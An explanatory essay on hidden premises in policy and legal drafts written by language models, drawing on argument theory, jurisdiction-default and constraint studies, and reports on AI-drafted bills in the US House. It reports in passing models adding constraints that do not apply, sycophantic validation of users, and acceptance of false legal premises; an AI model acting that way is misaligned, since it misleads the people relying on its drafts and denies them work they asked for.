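# Finding Hidden Premises in AI-Written Policy and Legal Drafts

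## What a hidden premise is

A hidden premise is something a text does not state but needs to be true for its conclusion or provision to hold. Officials, lawyers and policy staff now use language models (programs that generate text in reply to a written request, or prompt) to draft advice, bills and contracts, and these drafts have hidden premises just as human ones do. Suppose a town official asks a model what to do about holiday flats, and the reply includes this sentence:

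> The council should extend the existing licensing scheme to short-term lets and fine hosts who do not register.

For this to be good advice, the town must already have a licensing scheme, and the council must have the power to extend it by its own decision and to fine hosts who don't comply. Somebody has to find the hosts who stay off the register, which takes staff and probably data from the booking platforms. "Short-term lets" must also have a definite meaning in the applicable law, so that a woman who rents out a spare room every August can tell whether she has to register. These premises are all missing from the sentence, and the official may not have mentioned any of them in the prompt either.

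### The basic terms

A premise is a statement that someone offers, or relies on, as a reason for a conclusion. In "rents have risen fastest in streets with many holiday flats, so the council should license them", the first half is the premise. Bills and contracts usually don't argue for a conclusion, but their rules have premises too, in the sense that they depend on certain facts. For example, "The tenant may appeal to the Housing Tribunal within 14 days" works only if a Housing Tribunal exists and can hear that sort of appeal.

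A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted by its wording. Someone who writes "the existing licensing scheme" takes for granted that there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many expressions that carry presuppositions, including "the" with a noun and verbs such as "stop" and "continue". For example, "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. A presupposition normally survives when the sentence is denied or turned into a question, so "the council should not extend the existing licensing scheme" still presupposes that the scheme exists. Linguists call checking whether a presupposition survives denial a negation test. Reviewers of drafts use the same name for supposing that a premise is false and seeing whether the conclusion fails.

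In *Presumptions, Assumptions, and Presuppositions of Ordinary Arguments*, Plumer (2016) distinguishes what a single statement takes for granted from what the reasoning as a whole depends on. His example is the argument that serious crimes should get the most severe punishment possible, so they should get capital punishment. The first statement presupposes that there are serious crimes, while the step to the conclusion depends on capital punishment being the most severe punishment possible. Both are hidden premises if the conclusion needs them, but they differ in how easily a reviewer can spot them. In the licensing sentence, the word "existing" points to the scheme, but no word points to the power to fine, so a reviewer has to think of it unprompted.

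A default is the choice a model makes when a request leaves something open. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. A careful reply asks which country the user means or compares several. A risky reply describes the American rules to someone in Germany without saying that they apply only in the United States. The default in that reply is the choice of American law, and the hidden premise is that the reader is subject to it.

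A default need not stay hidden, though, because a draft can state it in one sentence. In *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for answers to information-seeking questions, graders treat the country as unknown unless the question contains a cue, such as the name of a US state or a US tax form. They mark down an answer that presents a US agency as the main authority, or treats at-will employment (the American rule that lets employers dismiss staff without giving a reason) as universal, unless the answer prominently states that its information is specific to the US.

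An error of commission is an error present in the text, such as an invented case or a wrong date. An error of omission is something necessary that the text leaves out, such as a controlling authority (a decision that the court must follow) or an exception. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which draws this distinction for AI-assisted legal drafting, makes the strong claim that nothing in the output points to what is absent, so the only way to find it is to redo the work. In an example from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark built on Korean judicial work, an answer about a Supreme Court ruling on a void mortgage contract got the conclusion right but left out legally essential material. The paper notes that a reader without the judgment would have little sign that anything was missing.

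A hidden premise may well be true, so it is not itself an error. But most errors of omission can usefully be rewritten as false hidden premises. For example, a memo that misses a controlling case depends on the premise that no controlling case points the other way. Once a reviewer has written that premise down, she can check it in a legal database. The research still takes time, so *From Process to Evidence* is right about the labour involved. But it goes too far in claiming that nothing in the output can point to an omission, because a stray agency name or the word "existing" sometimes does.

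### The unstated premise in argument theory

Philosophers since Aristotle have discussed arguments with unstated premises under the name "enthymeme". *Enthymemes* (2006) quotes a modern encyclopedia that defines an enthymeme as an argument that is invalid as it stands but becomes valid once one adds premises "thought too obvious or apparent to require explicit statement". (An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are.) In Aristotle's own example, translated in Hitchcock's *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, a speaker wants to show that an athlete called Doreius has won a contest with a crown for a prize. The speaker need only mention that Doreius won at the Olympics. Everybody knows that Olympic victors get a crown, so the hearer adds that premise himself.

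Aristotle's explanation works for a speaker who knows his audience. A language model often has no information about who will read its draft, and readers can't fill in the council's power to fine from common knowledge if the council has no such power. A gap in a machine draft may therefore be a harmless omission, as in the Dorieus example, or a real hole in the argument, and the two look the same.

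A gap in an argument proves little by itself, because nearly everyone leaves gaps, and a reviewer who flagged every incomplete argument would flag almost every argument. In samples of real arguments that Hitchcock reports, the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of arguments from scholarly books and 7.7% of those from calls to radio talk shows.

There is also usually more than one way to fill a gap. Hitchcock's example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal. One possible premise is that anything no more dangerous than something else should have the same legal status. Driving is a counterexample, because it is arguably no more dangerous than cycling, which needs no licence, yet nobody concludes that drivers should go unlicensed. A fairer premise covers only recreational drugs. Hitchcock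 advises choosing the most general premise that is plausible in the context.

He then argues that most such arguments have no missing premise. People who reason this way to themselves are not aware of leaving anything out, and they have no other audience to spare by doing so. On his view, the unstated generalisation is a rule they use to draw the conclusion, not a premise. This is a real dispute in logic, but it changes little for someone reviewing a draft. Plumer points out that one can treat the same proposition either as a premise or as a rule of inference. If the council has no power to fine, the advice fails either way.

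### Assumptions used and assumptions needed

The most important distinction here is between used and needed assumptions, which Robert Ennis, a philosopher known for his work on critical thinking, published in *Synthese* in 1982. *Unstated Premises* (Burke, 1985) quotes his definitions: used assumptions are "unstated reasons that a person actually used", and needed assumptions are propositions "needed to support the conclusion, to make the argument a good one". The two can differ. If a councillor wrote the licensing sentence herself, her used assumption might have been that such a scheme worked in a neighbouring town. The power to fine would still be a needed assumption, even if she had never thought of it.

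Saying that someone used an assumption is a way of explaining what they wrote, and Burke agrees with Ennis that it should be judged like any other explanation, by how well it fits what is known about the writer and the context. This is hard even with a live author. Delin, Chittleborough and Delin (1994), in *What is an Assumption?*, argue that most used assumptions are possibilities the person never considered, rather than thoughts stored in the mind. In one of their experiments, people tried to join nine dots with four straight lines, a puzzle that most people fail at first because they keep the lines inside the square. Half of them were told after a minute that a false assumption was holding them back, but their average solution time was almost identical to that of the others. This is limited evidence, because each group had 15 people and the design was, by their own account, fairly informal,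 but it fits the idea that people cannot simply look up what they have assumed.

When a model wrote the draft, the reviewer has even less information about why it says what it does. There may be no colleague who chose the words for a reason and can explain them later, and the person who typed the prompt may never have thought about licensing powers. The reviewer can ask the model why it recommended fines, but the reply is newly generated text, and nothing in it shows whether it describes how the recommendation was produced. However, the reviewer can work out which assumptions the text needs from the draft and from facts about the town, without any theory of what happened inside the model. The definition of a hidden premise is therefore based on what the text needs.

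Helgesson's *What Is Implicit?* (2002) gives this approach some independent support. He holds that whatever a text logically implies is implicit in it, even if the author did not intend it and would reject it. The same goes for what the context settles and for what the most plausible reading implies. The author's intention becomes decisive only when several readings are equally plausible and the reader needs one of them to make sense of the text. A machine-written draft may have no intention behind it to decide between those readings. If "short-term" could mean under 30 nights or under 90, asking what the model meant won't settle the question, and whoever is responsible for the draft has to pick a number.

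The notion of a needed assumption has its own weakness, which is Burke's main subject. The premise "if the stated reasons are true, then the conclusion is true" can close any gap. It is the weakest premise that does so, which makes it always at least as plausible as any alternative, but it is useless. Trudy Govier shows the opposite problem in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, where she tries to make two very short arguments from a history of science strictly valid and finds that five extra premises may still not be enough.

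Burke remarks that adding the bare "if... then" premise never helps, because it is never easier to test than the original step. This suggests that a premise is worth writing down when somebody can check it more easily than the advice as a whole. For example, "If the town has a scheme, the council should extend it" is no easier to check than the advice, but a lawyer can check "The licensing act lets the council add new classes of property by by-law" by reading the act. A premise list, the reviewer's written list of what must be true for a draft's advice to hold, consists of items worded like the second example.

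### Law, audience and constraints

Most hidden premises in policy and legal drafts concern the law, the audience or the constraints on action. These categories have loose boundaries and are meant to give a reviewer places to look.

Premises about law cover jurisdiction, date in force, definitions and powers. The licensing sentence could be sound in one country but unlawful in another, or it could rely on a scheme that the legislature has since repealed. A draft can also get jurisdiction wrong within a single country. *From Process to Evidence* cites a New York judge who named "jurisdictional slippage", such as ignoring appellate decisions that bind the court, as a major problem in AI-generated filings.

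Audience means who reads the text, whom it binds, and what those people know and can do. A council can act on the advice "The council should fine hosts", but a residents' association can only write to the council about it. With the duty to register, it is also unclear whether "host" means the owner, the tenant who sublets or the agency that manages the bookings. Helgesson gives the example of academic economists who make claims that they understand to be about models but that ordinary citizens take to be about real economies. A policy brief that repeats such a claim to a minister depends on the minister knowing the difference.

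Constraints are money, time, authority and procedure. Inspectors need salaries, and a scheme that starts in January may need a budget line that the council had to approve the previous October. Authority is easy to confuse with the legal powers in the first group. The law may let the council issue fines, but the licensing officer who asked for the draft may still need a committee vote to issue them. Procedure covers steps such as public consultation. If the council skips a compulsory step, a court may strike down a rule that was otherwise within the council's powers.

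### Fabricated citations and harmless assumptions

The best-known failure of language models in law is inventing cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that since late 2022, courts have sanctioned lawyers and people representing themselves for filings that cite authorities that do not exist or do not support the point at issue. It also reports that citation hallucination rates did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models. Rule-makers have responded with proposals such as one in Texas, which would require whoever signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

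Searching for the case name will normally expose a fabricated citation. A real case that the draft misstates or stretches too far is harder to catch, and *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) treats this failure as especially worrying in legal work, but the reviewer at least knows which judgment to read. A hidden premise is unstated, so she has nothing to look up until she puts it into words. For example, a memo on dismissing an employee could describe five real American cases accurately and still be worthless to an employer in Manchester, because it assumes that American law applies. The memo would pass the kind of check Texas proposes. *CrossLex* (2026), a benchmark that covers the law of China, Germany and California, lists jurisdiction confusion and incorrect legal citation as separate types of error.

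At the other extreme, some assumptions are not worth writing down. Delin and colleagues observe that someone who boils an egg assumes that it will not explode, and equally that it will not turn into a wombat, and the list could go on indefinitely. Burke makes the same point about arguments, noting that every inference depends on there being at least one thing that is either an inference or a polar bear. Plumer answers that such propositions belong to reasoning in general, so they are not assumptions of any particular argument.

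That excludes the polar bear but leaves many trivial premises. For example, the licensing advice depends on the council existing next year. This premise is load-bearing, meaning that the advice or the legal effect of the draft would change if it were false. It is still harmless, because in most towns nobody has reason to doubt it. The premise that the council has the power to fine is also load-bearing, but it can reasonably be doubted, because councils' powers vary from place to place and the model may not have had information about which council was asking.

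## How language models fill gaps in a request

A model that has no information about which council is asking will usually still produce a recommendation. Suppose the official typed only this:

> Draft a short recommendation on what the council should do about short-term lets.

The request leaves out the country, the council's powers, the budget, the intended reader and whether a licensing scheme exists. A colleague would already know most of this. The model has only the request and what it learned in training.

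### From an open request to a finished draft

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the request and the text so far, and adds one of the likelier ones. Training sets these probabilities according to which tokens tend to follow others in a very large body of writing. If most writing about holiday flats comes from places that already license rented property, "extend the existing licensing scheme" is a likely continuation, even if the town in question has no such scheme.

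That phrase then affects the rest of the draft, because the model chooses each token based on the earlier ones. The next sentences may set a renewal fee and propose a change to the scheme's conditions. Because these details fit together, the scheme looks more certain than the request justifies.

A simplified calculation shows what gets lost. Suppose the request could come from a town with a scheme or from a town without one. The probability of any given draft is then

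P(draft) = P(scheme) × P(draft | scheme) + P(no scheme) × P(draft | no scheme).

If a model gives a weight of 0.7 to towns with a scheme and 0.3 to towns without one, roughly seven drafts in ten will presuppose a scheme. Each of those seven will presuppose it completely, with no sign that the model gave any weight to the alternative. These numbers are invented, and a real model need not calculate in this way. Still, a reader who sees a single draft sees only one way of filling the gap and can't tell from it how close the alternatives were.

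Nothing in this process marks which parts the model supplied. A street name copied from the request and a licensing scheme the model added look the same in the finished text. A model can write "assuming that the council already licenses rented homes", but only if those words are a likely continuation of the text.

A request can also have gaps when the user believes it is complete. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, notes that ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long for the model to process. The user may not know which parts are still available. If the official named her country at the start of a long conversation, the model may no longer have that information when she asks for the by-law.

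### Which country's law

The most direct measurements of gap-filling in law concern jurisdiction. Wang and Suresh put each of their 60 prompts to the seven models in both English and Chinese, under three set-ups: no added instruction, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator then recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers relied on. For the English prompts, the results with no instruction and with the one-answer instruction were:

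| Instruction | Models developed in | US rules | Several countries | General principles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | United States | 29.2% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| None | China | 16.1% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| One answer only | United States | 69.6% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| One answer only | China | 81.1% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

When not told to give a single answer, models mostly compared countries or stayed general in English, so the common complaint that chatbots simply assume American law is too strong. But when a US-developed model settled on one country without being told to, it chose the United States 95.9% of the time. When models were told to give one answer, 74.5% of all English answers used American rules, and 53.3% of Chinese answers used China's. The language of the question served as a stand-in for the user's location, so a Chinese speaker in Toronto could get China's rules and an English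 speaker in Leeds could get American ones.

Drafting is probably closer to the one-answer condition, because a by-law can't compare four countries, so a model asked to write one has to choose. This is an inference, since Wang and Suresh tested bare phrases and not drafting requests, but it suggests that the 74.5% figure is more relevant to anyone who asks for a finished document. Wang and Suresh also mention a report from the 2026 tax season about accountants in Canada who had to correct AI-generated guidance that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers.

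It is less clear why English prompts lead to American rules. Wang and Suresh suggest that phrases such as "income tax" often appear near American agencies in the training data, and note that only about 8% of the training text for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, was in languages other than English. Feedback from mostly American raters is another possible cause. Wang and Suresh say their audit can't separate these causes from each other, or from provider instructions that the user doesn't see.

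Naming the place closes this gap, but the model can still make other errors. *Place Matters* (2025) tests whether models invent law by asking them legal questions that name Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Each reply must contain an answer, a law with an exact reference, and a summary of the cited provision. The test does not directly grade whether the answer is correct, so a reply could pass and still depend on a false premise about the user's situation.

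### Constraints that nobody states

Any lawyer would think to ask about jurisdiction, but other premises are so obvious that nobody would think to state them in a request. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed.

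Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested how general this failure is, starting with seven models whose internal probabilities can be inspected. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Six of the seven models recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. The car wash only shifted the curve towards driving. Distance would have made no difference if the need to bring the car had determined the answer.

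This matters for legal drafts because a legal requirement is either met or not. A council without the power to fine can't fine anyone, however well fines have worked elsewhere. If a model treats such a requirement as one consideration among several, enough material about successful fines could outweigh it. Li and colleagues did not test legal powers, so this is an extrapolation.

Their second test used 500 prompts and 14 models. On the 142 prompts where a hidden constraint applied, the models chose correctly 84.2% of the time on average. They did worst when something had to be physically present, as with the car (61.5%). They averaged between 81.7% and 93.3% on the other types of constraint, which include a service that does not offer what the plan needs and a missed procedural step or time window. Policy drafts often depend on premises like these, so the result is fairly encouraging.

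However, a correct answer does not show that the constraint had anything to do with it. A model that always recommends the more cautious option will do well on a test in which caution is always right. The third test, CORE-100, therefore used 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a tiny edit. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, removes the problem that the object is too heavy to carry. The score is

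S = p(A) − p(R),

where p(A) is how often the model chooses the cautious option when the constraint applies, and p(R) is how often it does so after the edit has removed the constraint. A model that is always cautious scores 1 − 1 = 0. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect record when the constraint applied, but it also chose the cautious option in 18% of trials where there was no reason to, and so came fourth of ten. Nine of the ten models scored below the human raters' 0.87. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the same raters' judgments had decided which scenarios went into the test.

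A model may therefore omit a constraint that applies or add one that does not, such as a consultation period the law does not require. Reviewers can at least see an added constraint in the draft.

Li and colleagues also tried three prompts that might help, including one that told the model to list the conditions necessary for the goal. Across four models, only one of the twelve model-prompt combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, which was small (0.04 on the same scale). For GPT-5.4, listing conditions left p(A) almost unchanged but made the model apply absent constraints more often. The same instruction had seemed clearly successful on their earlier 500-prompt test.

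Stating the missing fact in the prompt worked better for the models that had been missing it. It improved Llama 4 Scout's results by 16 percentage points, compared with at most 7 points for the seven models that gained least. The scenarios were all everyday choices between two options, in English, so they are weak evidence of how often a ten-page draft will miss a constraint. But they suggest that an official who knows her council has no power to fine should say so in the request.

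### Assumptions about the user

A request also leaves open what the person wants from the reply. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models for the three most likely descriptions of the user behind a message. (Sycophancy here means excessive agreement with the user or affirmation of their actions.) Most of the messages were personal: requests for advice, accounts of quarrels, and forum posts in which people who were in the wrong asked whether they were. The most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions for these messages was "seeking validation", which appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's outputs and 27% of Gemini's for the forum posts.

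Such descriptions could be unrelated to how the model produces its answers, so Cheng and colleagues tested for a connection. They had models score each message on nine scales, such as how much the user wants emotional support, and trained simple linear formulas to predict those scores from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Each formula gives a direction in those activations. Shifting the activations along the directions for validation and emotional support made the model's replies more validating, and shifting them the other way made the replies less so. The descriptions therefore capture something that affects behaviour, although Cheng and colleagues don't claim to have found the model's actual assumption. The direction for how much the user wants objectivity had the opposite effect to the one they predicted.

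This is useful to researchers, but a town official can't adjust a model's activations. Prompting a model to state its assumptions can itself change the reply. When models scored their assumptions about the user before replying, the replies could become more sycophantic.

Cheng and colleagues also theorize that models make these assumptions because they learn from conversations between people, and people expect something different from a machine. For 50 of the forum posts, participants who read the post as addressed to other people chose reassurance or empathy as the main thing sought 68% of the time, compared with 54% for those who imagined putting it to an AI system. The first group answered a question about what the asker was seeking, and the second about what they themselves would expect, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

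If something similar happens in policy work, a model asked for "a recommendation to extend licensing" might support the plan when the official wanted it tested. Nobody in this study asked for a policy draft, so this is a guess.

### Does preference training favour smooth answers?

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on human judgments. In one common method, people compare two replies to the same request, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. This could make the model less likely to ask questions. A rater who compares a finished recommendation with "Which country is the council in?" may well prefer the recommendation, especially if she has no real council in mind and so can't notice a false premise. The benefit of asking would appear only in the next reply, which she never sees.

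The method is well established, but this account of its effect on questions and caveats is conjecture. Wang and Suresh list human feedback as one possible reason for American defaults, and Cheng and colleagues measure assumptions about users, not the effect of raters' choices. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without rewards for useful questions and compare how often each version fills a gap without saying so. The comparative and general answers in Wang and Suresh's audit are evidence against the strongest form of the conjecture, because they show that training has not removed caution altogether.

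### False premises in the request

Sometimes the user fills the gap with a false premise. A council official might write "Draft a penalty notice under our licensing powers" when the council has no such powers. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, use the term contra-factual bias for a model's tendency to accept a false legal premise in a question and answer as if it were true. They asked, for example, why a judge had dissented in a case where that judge had not dissented. Models should reject the premise, but they often supplied reasons for the imaginary dissent. Across their questions about US federal cases, the rate of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

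Specialised legal research tools still make errors, although they should do better because they base their answers on searches of real cases and statutes. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions, including some with false premises. The tools gave false or wrongly supported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Searching a database helps prevent invented cases, but no database of judgments records that this council never adopted a licensing scheme.

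Both studies tested systems from 2024 or earlier, so their percentages shouldn't be read as current error rates. The underlying tendency has persisted, however. Cheng and colleagues cite 2026 research in which models failed to challenge false beliefs built into questions about cancer, and other work showing that models treat the user as a reliable source by default. Their own method of adjusting activations had little effect on the cancer questions. They suggest that changing a model's assumptions about the user can't make up for missing knowledge. The same would apply to a model with no information about the council's powers.

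### What developers say their models should do

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats misunderstanding the task as a separate risk. It tells the model to identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". An earlier version had a more specific heading, according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." That heading is a guideline, the level easiest to override, and under the 2025 version context alone can override a guideline. A user who writes "just give me the final text" may therefore have switched off the advice to state assumptions without knowing it existed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, the problem behind contra-factual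 bias.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, tells the model to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". This passage on helpfulness does not tell the model to list the assumptions it makes in answering. Elsewhere, the document warns that failing to help has significant downsides and is never automatically safe, which encourages the model to answer.

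"Genuine ambiguity" is a difficult test to apply to the request for a recommendation on short-term lets, because the request isn't obviously ambiguous. Every word is clear, but the request leaves out facts about the town, and a model can write a fluent answer without them. OpenAI's advice to look for actions that depend on assumptions fits this case better because it starts from what the answer needs. Both companies warn that their models do not always behave as the documents describe, so a reviewer can't use either document to predict what a particular draft will contain.

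### Asking first or listing assumptions

Asking has a clear advantage when the answer would change the whole document. A by-law written for the wrong country is useless, even with a list of assumptions at the top. Asking also gets the missing fact into the prompt, which helped the weaker models in the tests by Li and colleagues.

But Wang and Suresh point out that frequent requests for clarification slow people down and most burden newcomers who don't yet know the official vocabulary. The official may not know whether the council can fine hosts, and may have turned to the model partly for that reason. If the request comes from an automated process, there may be nobody to answer. A model can also only ask about gaps it detects. If nothing in the request suggests that the licensing scheme might not exist, the model is unlikely to ask whether it does.

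If the model lists its assumptions, the official can start checking them immediately. She can cross out "the council already licenses rented homes" if it is wrong, and pass "the council may issue fines by by-law" to a lawyer. The *WildSEEK* graders accept this approach for jurisdiction, and Wang and Suresh recommend stating the assumed scope at the start of the answer when the model has not asked about it. Neither approach has been proven in practice, and Wang and Suresh call for studies with real users.

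Readers may mistakenly take a list of premises to be complete. The list comes from the same process as the draft, so it can easily omit a premise that the draft relies on without stating. Li and colleagues also found that models apply constraints that aren't there, which suggests that some items on the list will be padding.

A model's questions should be limited to the few facts that the requester is bound to know and that shape the whole text: the country, who will decide, and whether a scheme already exists. The draft should state the rest as assumptions, especially legal points that someone will have to look up anyway. For the short-term lets request, that means about three questions before drafting, and a note with the draft that the power to fine still needs checking.

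## What hidden premises do to laws, policies and contracts

An unchecked premise does little harm until someone adopts the draft and other people act on it. Then the council hires an inspector, a host pays a fine, and perhaps a court hears an appeal. In the US House of Representatives, AI-written text has already started moving from draft toward adoption.

### Bills in the US House of Representatives

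The House Office of the Legislative Counsel employs lawyers who turn members' policy ideas into bills. In 2026, Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, which summarises the interviews, congressional staff and outside groups now use Claude and ChatGPT to write legislation, and the office's lawyers can't keep up with checking it.

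One person who works with the office gave the example of a bill that defines a state as one of the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. The hidden premise is that everyone the programme should reach comes under one of the 50 state governments. A staffer who wants a programme for the whole country could read the definition several times without objecting, because it matches everyday English.

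Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, gave a second example. In his view, AI has trouble choosing between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant as the way to deliver money. A press release could describe any of these as "$1,000 for families", but they work differently. A deduction reduces the income on which a household pays tax, so its value depends on the household's tax rate. An exclusion has a similar effect, because it leaves some kind of income out of the calculation from the start. A credit reduces the tax bill itself, and a grant is a payment that need not depend on tax at all. In simplified form, three households would receive:

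| Household | $1,000 deduction | $1,000 non-refundable credit | $1,000 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owes $8,000 in tax, top rate 22% | $220 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Owes $300 in tax, top rate 10% | $100 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Owes no income tax | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

A bill that uses a tax deduction to help poor families works only if those families pay income tax, and many don't. A grant needs, for example, an agency that can take applications and money that Congress has set aside. A model asked for a bill "to give families $1,000 towards childcare" has to pick one of these mechanisms, and the finished text may not show that there was a choice.

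Both examples are plausible, but neither is tied to a named bill. Ballou left the office in 2024, and his remark that AI "is going to miss those nuances" is a prediction. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* points out that congressional staff made mistakes with the same details long before they had chatbots.

### Why repair can take longer than drafting

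One anonymous person who has advised the office on technology told Politico that the office spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would spend writing them from scratch. Politico granted several sources anonymity because they weren't authorised to speak on the record. The Next Web reports no timings to support the claim. Warren Burke, who now heads the office, gave it some support in written testimony in March 2026, saying that text from outside often takes significantly longer to review and revise. But he meant text written by humans as well as by computers, so his statement doesn't show that AI drafts are worse.

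The claim is plausible. Suppose the childcare bill arrives written as a tax credit. It amends the tax code, defines eligibility by tax year and puts the tax authority in charge. If the member wanted to help families who owe no tax, the lawyer may have to change nearly every section. Before that, she has to find out what the member wanted, because she can't tell from the text whether somebody chose a credit or the model supplied one. She may not know a model was involved. One staffer told Politico that people who use AI tend not to talk about it.

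A lawyer who drafts from scratch can ask these questions first. TaxProf Blog describes how Ward Hussey, the principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives before he and his colleague John Buckley wrote the statutory language. A staffer who had to explain to Hussey why she wanted a credit would probably have noticed that it did nothing for families without a tax bill. But Congress had moved away from this practice long before AI. In the mid-1990s, the House's tax-writing committee began to require legislative language before its drafting meetings, so the text could be written before the policy was settled.

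Staff also learn by drafting. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* relays the concern that staff who use AI don't have to learn an issue as deeply. A year before the Politico report, Burke (2025) testified in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* that his office teaches staff to understand and explain legislation mainly through drafting, especially in sessions where they draft together. He added that the office's workload already left too little time for this. A staffer who arrives with a finished bill has less reason to ask for such a session, although these accounts include no measure of what staff know.

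Some bills may get no legal review from the office. The 2025 testimony describes a new "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and want nothing else done to it. This is a reasonable way to save lawyers' time for clients who want their advice, but a bill on that track could be introduced without any lawyer in the office asking whether "State" should include Washington DC. Warren Burke did not say how many bills take this route or how many of them a model wrote.

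### How much of the work comes from AI

Politico also cited a 72% rise in requests to the office between 2023 and 2025, from 3,271 to 5,623. This figure covers only the first 60 days of each two-year Congress and doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Over the first 13 months, requests rose only 5.7%, from 21,979 in the previous Congress to 23,239 in the current one, according to The Next Web.

Excluding the first 60 days of each Congress, there were 17,616 requests in the current Congress and 18,708 in the previous one. If requests were counted the same way in both sets of testimony, demand after the initial rush was slightly lower than two years earlier. This is evidence against a large increase in bills, at least up to early 2026.

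The longer trend also began too early for chatbots to explain most of it. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress and 10,564 in the 2023–24 Congress. Nearly four-fifths of the increase had happened by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had been public for about a month. Roll Call's *Congressional agencies look for boost amid government downsizing* (2025) reports another possible source of work. Warren Burke testified that Congress might be asking for more detailed bills because the Supreme Court had recently overturned Chevron deference, the doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

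If AI is adding to the office's work, it may be by making each request take longer, but the evidence for that is still mostly interviews. In March 2026, Warren Burke spoke of a future increase, saying the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". Politico reported that no bill voted on by either chamber had turned out to be entirely AI-written. The case therefore shows that drafts reaching the office contain hidden premises, but not that those premises remain in enacted laws.

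### References that anyone can look up

In April 2026, South Africa's government withdrew a draft AI policy that contained at least six fictitious references. Outsiders could find these by searching for the titles, without knowing South African law or how the country's ministries work. The government could also withdraw the policy before anyone had to comply with it.

If the references had all been real but the policy had given a new duty to a regulator with no legal power to carry it out, a search for the cited titles would not have revealed the problem. Someone would have had to know the regulator's founding statute, or suspect a problem and read it. This example is invented, and the withdrawal doesn't show whether the real policy's other premises were sound.

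Software can sometimes catch a false presupposition too. The House uses the Comparative Print Suite to show how a bill would change the US Code, the collected federal statutes. The tool returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. An instruction to "strike paragraph (3)" presupposes that paragraph (3) exists, so the tool should have trouble with it if the paragraph doesn't. But a definition of "State" that leaves out Washington DC fits into the Code, and the tool has no information about whom the member wanted to help.

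### Real cases from the wrong court

The New York judge's complaint, mentioned earlier, about "jurisdictional slippage" in AI-generated filings concerns a premise that a search for case names would also miss. New York calls its main trial court the Supreme Court. The Appellate Division, which has four regional departments, sits above it, and the Court of Appeals sits above both. A trial judge in Rochester must follow the Fourth Department. If the Fourth Department hasn't ruled on a point, the judge normally follows the other departments until it does.

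Suppose a tenant in Rochester uses a chatbot to write a brief, and the brief relies on a First Department decision from Manhattan. The case exists, the quotation is exact, and the summary is fair. But the argument still depends on the premise that the Fourth Department, which covers Rochester, hasn't decided the point differently. If it has, the brief fails. New York's Supreme Court is a trial court, so someone who assumes it is the state's highest court could make an even worse mistake by treating one trial judge's decision as binding on the whole state.

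The complaint comes from one judge, so it can't show how common the problem is. There is better evidence that AI text in court filings is increasing. *From Process to Evidence* cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share flagged by an AI-text detector rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, and the sample covers only federal filings, but the increase is large. The paper also mentions judges who say AI is making filings by people without lawyers better organised without improving their arguments. One would expect this if a model supplies structure and fluent prose but has no reliable information about which court's decisions apply.

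### From draft to lawsuit

The town's holiday-flat by-law shows how a false premise could pass from a draft into law. Suppose the model writes, "The council may impose a penalty of £500 on any host who fails to register." The committee debates whether £500 is too much, agrees to it and sends the by-law to the full council, which adopts it. An officer sends notices to 40 hosts. Most pay, but one hires a lawyer, who finds that the licensing act gives the council no power to fine.

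If the court agrees, the council loses the case, probably pays some of the host's costs and may have to refund the other fines. The refunds would come to £20,000 if every host had paid. The council may also have counted on the income in its next budget, and another town may have copied the by-law. Hosts who paid without arguing may never learn that they didn't have to. At the drafting stage, somebody could have caught the error by spending an hour with the act.

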